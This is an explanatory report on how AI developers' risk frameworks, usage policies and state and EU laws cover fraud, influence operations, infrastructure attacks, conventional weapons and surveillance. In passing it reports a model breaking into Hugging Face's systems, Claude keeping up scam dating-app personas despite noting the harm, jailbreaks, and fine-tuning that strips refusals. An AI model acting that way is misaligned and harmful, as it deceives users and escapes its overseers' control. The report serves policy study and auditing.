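# Misuse Thinly Covered by Frontier AI Developers' Catastrophic-Risk Safeguards: Fraud, Influence Operations, Critical Infrastructure, Conventional Weapons and Surveillance

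## Where developers handle misuse: risk frameworks and usage policies

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use two systems to prevent people from doing harm with those models. One is the catastrophic-risk framework, a published document in which a developer names the severe risks it tests for and says what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. The other is the usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with a model, which the developer enforces mainly by monitoring accounts and banning offenders. Developers apply frameworks mainly before they release a model and usage policies mainly afterwards.

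Developers' risk frameworks and usage policies both cover biological weapons, which get the strongest protection. Five other kinds of misuse get less: fraud at scale, influence operations (covert campaigns to shift public opinion), attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, conventional weapons, and surveillance. "Conventional weapons" here means all weapons other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, including firearms, explosives, missiles and armed drones.

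### How a framework works

Anthropic released the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

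The process starts with threat modeling, in which a developer's staff and outside experts work out how someone could cause a particular disaster and which steps a model might make easier. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, checking customers' identities or monitoring accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, then describes two rounds of assessment. The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

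Thresholds for misuse usually depend on uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with a model than with the means they already had. A model that repeats a library book gives little uplift, even if the subject is alarming. Uplift is measured against a baseline, and OpenAI's biological threshold, which METR reproduces, uses the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year matters because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could find a small increase every time and never reach the threshold.

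Developers differ in how firmly they bind themselves to act when a model crosses a risk threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches the level it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. At the next level, Critical, it requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic's first framework made a stronger written commitment. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, and the current version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason for the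 change is that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### How a usage policy works

Usage policies are much broader than risk frameworks, since a company can forbid a harm without showing that it is catastrophic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* opens its universal standards with a ban on illegal activity, and an earlier version named fraud, scams and phishing. Anthropic can also make exceptions by signing contracts with some government customers that adjust the restrictions to their public mission and legal authority.

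Rules don't prevent misuse on their own, so developers need ways to notice when someone breaks them. They use automated detection and threat-intelligence teams, which investigate malicious users, ban them and report on what they did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that its team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include fraud, influence operations, surveillance and conventional weapons, as well as hacking and biology. The investigators' findings can also lead to new rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) added a section on breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure after the company's first threat report described such misuse.

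The two systems are not fully separate. Developers train models to refuse many things that only the usage policy forbids, and they check the results before release. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult conversations based on real traffic and on tasks in which the model acts on its own, including some requests to help commit fraud. These checks measure whether the model behaves acceptably when someone asks, but not how much it could help a fraudster who got past its refusals, which is what a capability threshold would be based on. A poor score on fraud also does not trigger the requirements of OpenAI's framework, because it tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

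Usage policies are even harder to enforce for open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's monitoring, so the developer has no account to investigate or ban. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that training it on a few dozen examples of harmful answers can sometimes be enough to remove them. Preventing misuse of these models therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

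### Full protection: the biological case

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows in detail how a developer treats a harm covered by both its risk framework and its usage policies. A model reaches the High threshold when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the full engineering work without a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests for High, all on laboratory troubleshooting, because OpenAI thinks hands-on skill is one of the main things novices lack. On 322 virology questions, the model scored 56%, against about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. It also beat the expert mark on finding faults in unpublished lab procedures, but fell short on published ones. On 60 questions about know-how that scientists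 rarely write down, it scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. It had declined to answer many of these questions, however, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Counted that way, the model passed the expert mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The model did not pass the mark on any of OpenAI's four current tests for Critical.

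A model with High status gets several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block prohibited ones. A fast classifier scans every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity, and passes what it finds to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers in forbidden categories. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these classifiers may face human review, tighter restrictions or a ban. The safeguards also inconvenience honest scientists, because biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Help with a failed virus experiment, for example, could speed up a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI therefore runs a program that gives vetted life-science organizations wider access, but it still monitors their use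 and blocks the most dangerous help.

The last ingredient is evidence that the safeguards hold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested the protected model on requests it thought a model should refuse. The model refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, and answered 95.3% of harmless requests. Four private organizations also searched for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Even with full protection, about one in six of SecureBio's harmful requests got through. OpenAI argues that a would-be attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps, so frequent refusals and an eventual ban would get in the way even if the model answered some requests. That is a hypothesis about how people build biological weapons, and it may not apply to other harms.

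### Two requests

Suppose someone with a little laboratory training asks a model to help make a virus spread more easily. Under its risk framework, the developer will already have tested the model, found it capable enough to worry about and put safeguards in place. The model will probably refuse. If clever wording gets it to answer, a classifier should catch the answer. If the person keeps trying, the developer becomes suspicious of the account and enforces its usage policy.

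In a similar case in May 2026, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help write a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, including how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange. The company's investigators then traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. They banned the accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days, and the platform's developer later changed it to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards. The chikungunya research continued even though Anthropic's classifier and account enforcement had both worked as intended.

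Classifiers also miss some worrying biology requests. In another of Anthropic's cases, they did not block a customer from using Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal was about weakening a virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune response would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that effect.

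Someone planning to defraud strangers on a dating app might ask a model for affectionate messages to send them. No framework threshold for fraud has prompted the developer to measure how much its model could help with this, or to build proportionate defenses. The model will probably refuse if the person states the plan, but a sensible fraudster would ask only for a friendly message. OpenAI's two-stage monitor would have no grounds to escalate that request, because it involves neither biology nor hacking. The argument that an attacker needs help with many difficult steps offers little reassurance here, because the fraudster can use each message immediately, without further help.

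Developers are best able to stop this request at the account level, once they can see a pattern across many conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic found a real operation of this type. An app studio based in China had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. Over two weeks, these invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's standing instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where its own reasoning had noted the harm. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, but only after these conversations had taken place.

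The difference may be due partly to the difficulty of detecting fraud, and not only to neglect. A pathogen request contains words and concepts that a classifier can learn to recognize, whereas a romantic message written for a scam can be identical to a sincere one. A fraud classifier modeled on the biological one might catch little fraud and annoy many honest customers. But a developer could still use other parts of the framework, such as setting a threshold for fraud or measuring uplift to fraudsters before release, without being able to recognize a scam from a single message.

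### Which harms get only the usage policy

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on safeguards focuses on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. METR's table of the threats that the twelve developers cover does not list fraud, conventional weapons or surveillance. It lists manipulation for two of the twelve, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Attacks on infrastructure fall under cybersecurity, and OpenAI includes the disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic scenarios.

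Developers can apply some of the safeguards they use for biological risks to another harm without applying the rest. Anthropic, for example, recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which extend a type of safeguard familiar from biology to part of the conventional-weapons problem. Assessing how well a developer covers a harm therefore requires checking each measure separately, as well as whether the framework names the harm.

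Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says that it concentrates on catastrophic risks and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns." Anthropic's *Risk Report* is likewise limited to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks." Anthropic therefore chose, at a general level, to handle other harms outside the framework, but these statements don't show that anyone estimated how bad surveillance, for example, could get with a more capable model and concluded that monitoring and bans would be enough. For each of the five harms, it remains to be established whether the usage policy is the only safeguard and whether the developer chose that arrangement or arrived at it by default.

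## How to check what a developer's safeguards cover

Developers rarely describe all their measures against a harm in one place, so an auditor has to collect several documents and ask the same questions about each kind of misuse. For surveillance, one question is whether a ban is the only protection. This procedure shows which measures a developer has committed to, but it can't show whether they work.

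### Which documents to collect

An audit requires the developer's catastrophic-risk framework, any framework it publishes to comply with the law, its usage policy and its latest test results. The test results appear in a system card, which accompanies a particular model, or in a risk report, which can cover several models.

The frameworks that developers write to comply with laws are easy to overlook because they are newer. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and developers now write further documents to comply with such laws. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for both California and the EU. It covers offensive hacking, CBRN weapons, loss of human control over a model and, unlike the voluntary Preparedness Framework, harmful manipulation. Someone who read only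 the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's frameworks leave out influence operations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Anthropic separates its documents in a similar way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, and separate compliance frameworks cover the definitions in laws such as SB 53.

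An auditor should record the date of every document, since some change within weeks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, which went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May and version 3.4 in July. Most of these revisions were small, but version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older and may soon change more. Its second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and in November it published *Managing frontier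 AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to public release. Anyone auditing OpenAI after that should check for a new framework before relying on the 2025 text.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every model, so test results for the newest model may appear only in its system card. The risk reports are still worth reading because, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, each one must set out the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Any reason the company has for leaving out a harm should appear there.

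### The six questions

The coverage checklist consists of six yes-or-no questions, which an auditor asks about each kind of misuse.

1. Does the usage policy ban it?
2. Does a framework list it as a risk that the developer intends to manage?
3. Does it have a capability threshold?
4. Does the developer test models for it before release?
5. Does it have dedicated safeguards, beyond general refusal training and account monitoring?
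6. Can a bad test result hold back a release under a written rule?

A "yes" often needs a short note, for example when a developer lists a risk, because listing alone commits it to very little. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category," its term for a capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet its criteria for close tracking. OpenAI commits to studying the threat and finding better ways to measure it, but sets no High or Critical threshold, so no test result on nuclear weapons can trigger the requirements that apply to biology.

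The answer on testing should state whether the developer ran a capability test, which measures how much help the model could give, or only a behavior test, which measures how it responds to harmful requests. OpenAI runs its behavior tests on the model without its surrounding safeguards and builds them from difficult cases that earlier models handled badly. The scores therefore don't estimate how often people succeed in misusing the product, but they are useful for comparing one model with the next.

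Developers also use tests for one danger to assess another. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category. It prioritizes the biological tests, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe, and uses them as indicators for the whole category. OpenAI therefore has a threshold for chemical weapons but may not measure the chemical risk directly. Similarly, a general hacking test may or may not show whether a model has the skills to attack power grids and water systems.

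For release decisions, the auditor should look for a rule that connects a particular result to a particular consequence, and find out who applies it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions, so the company enforces the rule on itself. A written rule still lets outsiders notice when a developer has broken it, which they can't do if the developer has only promised to take a risk seriously.

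### OpenAI, domain by domain

The table below applies the checklist to OpenAI's two frameworks and to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It includes biological weapons for comparison.

| Kind of misuse | Ban | Listed risk | Threshold | Test before release | Dedicated safeguards | Rule for holding back release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capability and behavior | Yes | Yes |
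| Attacks on infrastructure | Yes | Yes, under cybersecurity | Yes, for hacking in general | Capability, for hacking in general | Yes, for hacking | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes | Yes, in the legal framework only | No | No capability test required | Monitoring after release | In principle |
| Fraud | Yes | No | No | Behavior only | None in either framework | No |
| Conventional weapons | Yes | No | No | Behavior only, for violence | Partly, for violence | No |
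| Surveillance | Yes | No | No | No capability test required | None in either framework | No |

The column on bans is the least informative. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid fraud and scams, election interference, malicious hacking, developing or procuring weapons, and monitoring or profiling people without their authorization. Every row therefore gets a "yes," although the protection behind the bans varies enormously.

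**Attacks on infrastructure** come closest to the biological standard, because OpenAI treats them as part of cybersecurity. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for hacking, but the upper two largely repeat High and Critical, so an auditor who counted them as additional thresholds would count the same protection twice.

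OpenAI has already acted on its cyber threshold. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. According to OpenAI, it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran an Astra model with tools, and it kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

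This episode is good evidence that a threshold can impose real burdens on a developer, but weaker evidence about misuse. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the new measures were meant to stop models from acting outside their limits rather than to stop customers from attacking a power station. The framework also left OpenAI considerable discretion. It calls for halting development at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides what is adequate.

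OpenAI includes **influence operations** under harmful manipulation, one of the four categories in its legal framework. The table of contents lists manipulation under "Risk tiers" beside hacking and CBRN weapons, but the manipulation section contains no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It explains that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which assigned persuasion to measures outside the Preparedness Framework, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

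The rule on release formally applies to manipulation. Under the legal framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first reduces them. But the company decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category, and manipulation has no tiers. It is hard to see what test result could hold back a model because of manipulation risk, so the table entry is "in principle" rather than "yes."

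**Fraud** is missing from both frameworks, although a search for related words would find some apparent matches. The legal framework mentions extortion and theft in its definition of loss of control, which concerns crimes that a model commits autonomously. The Preparedness Framework mentions social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) in a passage about whether a model could carry out a long operation without human direction. Neither passage covers a person who uses a model to write to victims. That leaves only the behavior test in GPT-6 Astra's system card, and no published rule makes a release depend on its result.

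**Conventional weapons** get somewhat more attention through OpenAI's work on violence. OpenAI tested how GPT-6 Astra responds to requests for help planning a violent attack and to conversations in which violent intent becomes clear only gradually. Its "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, and its jailbreak tests cover violence as well as biology and hacking. These safeguards and tests could well stop someone planning a shooting. They do not measure how much a model could help someone design or build a weapon, and a person with that aim may never mention an attack.

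**Surveillance** is the least covered of the five. Neither framework lists it, so OpenAI has not said how capable a model would have to be before it became too useful for tracking people. The remaining safeguards are the ban, the model's trained refusals, and the investigation of suspicious accounts.

### How Anthropic compares

Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. The other two thresholds concern AI systems that might sabotage important work and AI that automates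 research.

The policy therefore has no threshold for hacking and doesn't cover attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic's voluntary framework is narrower than OpenAI's on this point. Anthropic may still have such a threshold elsewhere, because it uses separate documents to meet its legal obligations. An auditor would have to check those before answering "no" for the company as a whole.

Weapons do appear in the threshold for automated research. It applies to AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess and expects faster AI research to bring forward all the other threats. The threshold also concerns shifts in the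 balance of power between countries, so a model could be very useful to someone building an illegal firearm or arming a drone and still fall far below it.

Anthropic's policy on release is less firm than OpenAI's, even for biology. It lists the company's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry side by side in a table, so readers can easily mistake the recommendations for promises. For biological weapons that people with basic training could make, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its existing protections, which include classifiers, special access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. It expects these protections to meet its recommended standard but does not guarantee that they will.

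The policy also has no general rule that a bad result stops a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to release a model after reviewing the risk report. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. Anthropic does commit to delay development when it clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause at any time, though this does not oblige it to do so.

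### How broad other developers' frameworks are

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks extends the audit to other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. It is mainly useful for checking which risks each framework lists. It covers the frameworks that existed in December 2025, so its findings are a year old.

| Kind of misuse | OpenAI, both frameworks | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Other developers, METR's comparison of December 2025 |
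|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | Thresholds for hacking | No threshold | Under cybersecurity |
| Influence operations | Listed, no threshold | Not listed | Listed by Google DeepMind and NVIDIA |
| Fraud | Not listed | Not listed | Not a separate category |
| Conventional weapons | Not listed | Weapons development, as an example of automated research | Not a separate category |
| Surveillance | Not listed | Not listed | Not a separate category |

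The row on influence operations has changed most since METR published its comparison. METR did not list OpenAI for manipulation, but OpenAI added the category to its legal framework about five months later. Google DeepMind still has stronger written coverage, since it sets a threshold for manipulation and OpenAI does not. Other developers may have made similar additions in 2026 to comply with the same laws, so an auditor should treat METR's list as a starting point.

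A comparison by category can also miss a harm that a developer lists under another heading. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta included large-scale fraud and scams among the outcomes it aimed to prevent, but placed them under cybersecurity, so a reader who relied only on METR's categories would not find them.

With those qualifications, developers fairly consistently give the most complete treatment to harms that fit the categories of CBRN weapons and hacking. Infrastructure gets some of this coverage because people often attack it by hacking. Surveillance and most work on conventional weapons fit neither category.

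### Common misreadings

An auditor can easily mistake a rule in a usage policy for a safeguard, so they should also look for the means of enforcing it, such as a classifier that covers the subject or an investigation that led to a user being banned. An open-weight model may have neither.

A developer may also have safeguards against a harm that its framework omits. OpenAI notes in the Preparedness Framework that its safety measures address many risks less severe than those the framework covers. Anthropic is a clearer example, since it has explosives classifiers even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for explosives. When the frameworks omit a harm and the system card reports no relevant test, the checklist entry should be "none published." Developers have reasons to keep some defenses secret, since a detailed description could help people avoid them.

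The length of a threat report's chapter on fraud depends on how much fraud the investigators happened to find and how much of it the company chose to publish, so a long chapter isn't reliable evidence of great effort. Even a detailed case, such as Anthropic's account of the fake dating apps, doesn't show what share of similar operations the company catches, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Readers would learn more from knowing how long such operations usually run before a developer finds them, and how many investigators it assigns to each kind of misuse.

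## Which harms count as catastrophic

A developer's framework covers a kind of misuse only if it fits the developer's definition of a catastrophe, and developers now work with several definitions at once. OpenAI has its own, California and New York have written another into law, and the EU has a third. OpenAI and the two states set a minimum size for the harm, in deaths or dollars. They also restrict how the harm can occur, and for fraud and conventional weapons those restrictions can matter more than the minimum size.

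### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for Tracked Categories, which are capabilities that create a risk meeting five criteria. OpenAI based these criteria partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

1. **Plausible:** someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
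3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost."
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

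OpenAI's criteria apply to capabilities rather than individual crimes, so a billion-dollar scam would not settle whether the company should track fraud. OpenAI would have to judge whether more capable models could plausibly raise fraud losses into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

An old crime such as fraud can meet the "net new" criterion if AI makes it possible on a new scale, for new offenders or at a much lower cost. OpenAI already reasons this way about hacking, where the danger it associates with the High threshold is a greater volume of existing kinds of cyberattack. The fact that people committed fraud before 2021 is therefore a weak argument that it fails the test.

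The fifth criterion is harder for fraud to meet. Each victim's loss is immediate, but the total becomes severe only after many thefts, and banks, police and developers can intervene before then. The wording does not specify whether the "outcome" is one theft or all of them together. Unlike the state laws, OpenAI's framework does not require the damage to come from a single event.

### The single-incident clause in California and New York

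SB 53 is the California law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk has to pass a test of size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident." In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

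- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's condition about human oversight applies to the crimes but not to the CBRN weapons. The law covers expert-level help with a nerve agent however closely a terrorist directs the model, but it does not cover a power grid attack in which a hacker directs the model, even if the damage passes $1 billion. This is easy to miss because the legislature's findings at the start of the act mention malicious uses and AI-enabled hacking. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the category more accurately as "autonomous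 criminal activity."

Under SB 53, property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen money almost certainly qualifies, but a fall in share value does not. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can find in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models.

New York's RAISE Act has practically the same definition as California's law, with the same figures and exclusions. The official text, New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must also register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the act had a higher threshold for deaths, set at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to a law firm's comparison of the two states, Davis Wright Tremaine's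 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed that version and adopted California's wording. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Large developers in California don't have to set thresholds or publish assessments for harms outside the definition. They also don't have to report such a harm to the state when it happens, unless it counts as a critical safety incident on other grounds, such as a death after someone steals a model. The same will apply to New York's developers from January.

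### Looser wording in OpenAI's legal framework and the EU Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's figures but words them more loosely. It defines systemic risk as "including" the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in "property damages or losses" from a single incident. The word "including" makes the figures an example rather than a minimum, so a harm spread over many incidents could in principle qualify. But OpenAI limits the definition, for now, to four categories, so a harm of any size must fall under cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

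These are also the four named risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess these four and are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including those to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) cites risks from the Code's wider list, such as major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harms to democratic processes.

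The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, which makes the EU's definition the broadest of those compared here. It is also the least predictable, because each developer looks for risks and decides which to add, so two developers could examine the same evidence on fraud and reach different conclusions. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so a company that builds fake dating apps on someone else's model has no duties under it.

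### Four invented cases

Four hypothetical cases, in all of which people use a frontier model, show how the definitions apply. In the first, one fraud operation takes $2,500 from each of 500,000 people, or $1.25 billion in all. In the second, fifty separate operators take $25 million each, for the same total. In the third, a drone attack kills 20 people. In the fourth, an influence campaign changes the result of an election but kills nobody and destroys no property.

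| Case | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud operation, $1.25 billion | Too small | Large enough, but may fit no category | Only if the model acted without meaningful oversight | Only if the developer adds fraud as a risk |
| Fifty operators, $25 million each | Too small | Below the example figure, and may fit no category | No | Only if the developer adds fraud as a risk |
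| Drone attack, 20 deaths | Too small | Below the example figure, and fits a category only if the model acted autonomously | No, unless many others are badly hurt and the model acted without meaningful oversight | Only if the developer adds such attacks as a risk |
| Changed election | No deaths or direct economic damage | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation |

**The single fraud operation** passes several of California's tests. The loss is above $1 billion, money is property, and SB 53 counts "theft by false pretense," which means getting someone's property by deceiving them. It is less clear whether the operation is a single incident, because the act defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident." One operator with one plan suggests one incident, but a court could instead treat it as 500,000 separate thefts of $2,500 each.

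Whether the operation meets the definition probably depends on the condition about oversight, even if the victims lose the same amount in every case. If the fraudsters choose the targets, edit the messages and move the money themselves, the operation falls outside the definition. If they set up an AI agent and come back a month later to collect the money, it probably falls inside. It is less clear whether checking a dashboard every morning would count as "meaningful" supervision.

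Under OpenAI's legal framework, a theft that the model commits autonomously counts as loss of control. If people direct the operation, it is unclear whether any category fits. The framework describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior," which arguably covers a scammer who talks a widow into emptying her savings account. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, so OpenAI probably did not have fraud in mind. Under the Preparedness Framework, the operation causes less than 1% of the required damage, and fraud would qualify only if OpenAI foresaw far larger losses.

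**The fifty operators** don't count as catastrophic under California law because it requires the losses to come from a "single incident." Each operator takes only one-fortieth of the required amount, so it makes no difference whether the model worked alone. A lawyer would struggle to argue that the incident was something the operators shared, such as a jailbreak they all used, because the text requires the incident to involve the model committing the theft. If investigators later found that one organizer had directed all fifty, the losses might count as a single incident. The EU Code has no single-incident requirement, so a developer has no reason to treat this case differently from the first.

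**The drone attack** kills too few people to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50, but the California law also counts serious injuries, and 31 of those would bring the total to 51. The attack would still not qualify if a person picked the target and launched the drones, however many people died. Drones are not CBRN weapons, and the murder clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A chemical attack carried out with a model's expert-level help would qualify once it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. OpenAI's legal framework makes a similar distinction. Its loss-of-control category includes killings by a model that acts autonomously, but no category covers a drone attack that a person directs.

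**The influence campaign** meets neither part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It harms no one physically and takes no property, and election interference is not one of the listed crimes, so the campaign would not count even if a model ran it entirely by itself. The EU Code and OpenAI's legal framework both name this kind of harm, but OpenAI judged in 2025 that persuasion did not meet the criteria of its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the legal framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

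Surveillance would usually not count as catastrophic under SB 53, for the same reason as the influence campaign, and the act excludes lawful federal surveillance whatever its effects. The EU's concern with fundamental rights provides the clearest basis for including surveillance.

### Harms that nobody can correct afterwards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the fullest case for narrow definitions. Companies can manage many risks by watching for harm and responding to it, but this fails when the full harm occurs with too little warning for them to respond. The Forum therefore thinks frameworks are most valuable for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. Large in scale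 means severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The Forum argues that sorting risks by severity lets organizations allocate their resources proportionately, and notes that governments do the same. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The Forum also argues that governments broadly agree about these extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. The point about culture is fair for influence operations, since countries may disagree about what counts as propaganda, but not for fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere.

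The argument about correction fits the fraud cases fairly well. An operation with 500,000 victims takes time, people complain, banks notice the payments, and a developer can ban the accounts. Courts may recover some of the money. The argument fits the other two cases less well. Nobody can reverse 20 deaths, so the drone attack would qualify if the definitions were based only on irreversibility. An election is also hard to undo, because even if investigators exposed the campaign within a month, the winner would probably stay in office.

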